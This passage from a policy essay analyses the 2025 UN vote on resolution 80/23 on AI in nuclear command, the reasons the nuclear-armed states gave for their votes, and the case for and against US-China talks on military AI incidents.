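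The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United Nations lists Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic as the only countries without nuclear weapons that voted against it. Bjertén and Varella add that some allies protected by nuclear-armed states also withheld support.

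| State | Vote in the Assembly | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | The text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | |
| China | Abstained | Similar to those of the other nuclear powers, according to RSIS |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out some nuclear risks from AI and ignored differences in how states run and disclose their systems |
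| India | Abstained | |

*Votes of the nuclear-armed states on resolution 80/23, with the reasons that RSIS reports.*

France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three Western powers, criticised the resolution and then repeated their promise of human control in the next sentence. They evidently did not object to that principle.

However, the resolution went further than their promise. The promise covers actions critical to a nuclear decision, while the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) covers whole command and communications systems. These might include software that reroutes messages around a damaged radio station, where a human check could cause a dangerous delay. The complaint about benefits therefore has some merit. The text mentions that AI could help verify disarmament, but not that it could make nuclear command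 more reliable.

Who wrote the promise probably mattered as well. A government can interpret its own promise as it likes, whereas a resolution lets countries without nuclear weapons ask whether the nuclear powers are complying. RSIS thinks four of the five recognised nuclear powers voted no because even a non-binding text can create expectations about how they should behave. Mexico had tried to reassure them by telling the committee that the draft proposed no new mechanism or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). But the resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

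On the same day, China voted for the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI, and Britain and France did not oppose it. All three were willing to let the UN discuss military AI in general but would not support a demand about their nuclear command systems. The United States opposed both texts, and Arms Control Today connects its votes to Trump's wish to win a race for global dominance in AI.

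### Why rivals may need to talk more than allies do

The strongest argument for talks between Washington and Beijing is that they could reduce the risk of escalation. An accidental war would most likely begin with one side misreading the other, and talks among allies can do little to prevent that.

If a Chinese naval drone rammed an American ship, American commanders would urgently need to know whether an officer had ordered it or the software had failed. They could not learn this from common NATO tests, even after years of work on them. The incident channel would be useful here, even though it limits no weapons, because a Chinese official could use it to tell them what had happened and offer to recall the other drones.

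The commanders would still have to believe the official, who might be passing off a deliberate attack as a malfunction. Regular meetings before a crisis might help, particularly if each side explained which of its systems need human approval and how it would stop one that went wrong. Agreeing beforehand on which incidents to report would also help commanders interpret silence. If China had always reported failures promptly, a collision it did not explain would look more like a deliberate act.

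Allies can also reduce this risk through better testing, which would make American drones less likely to ram a Chinese ship. But testing would not help either side interpret a collision or affect China's software.

### Objections to a deal between two

The most basic objection is that other countries have no say, although a nuclear war would kill people far beyond China and the United States. Zimbabwe (2025), which has no nuclear weapons, supported the UN resolution as a demand for "total and uncompromised human control" until governments eliminate nuclear weapons. The Lima statement falls far short of that. If people come to see it as the standard, countries that also want rules on AI advice may find it harder to get them. The statement also does not cover Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

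Two-country deals also depend heavily on the people who make them. The Lima statement was one sentence in the readout of a meeting with a departing president. Public knowledge of the military part of the Shenzhen understanding comes mostly from one American official's interview, and a later president could drop the understanding without withdrawing from a formal agreement. The restatement of October 2025 is some evidence against this worry, but it concerned a policy the United States already considered in its own interest. An understanding that required either country to give something up would be easier to abandon.

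Finally, Washington may need to talk to its allies before it can offer much more. It could promise human control over American nuclear weapons on its own, and Britain and France could do the same for theirs. Limits on conventional forces would be harder to offer alone. If the United States offered to require human approval for every drone attack, China would want to know whether Japan, South Korea and Australia would accept the same rule, since their forces might fight alongside American ones. Those governments would want to hear about the offer before it became public. They could discuss beforehand which limits they would accept, but if they settled every detail among themselves, American negotiators would have little left to bargain with.
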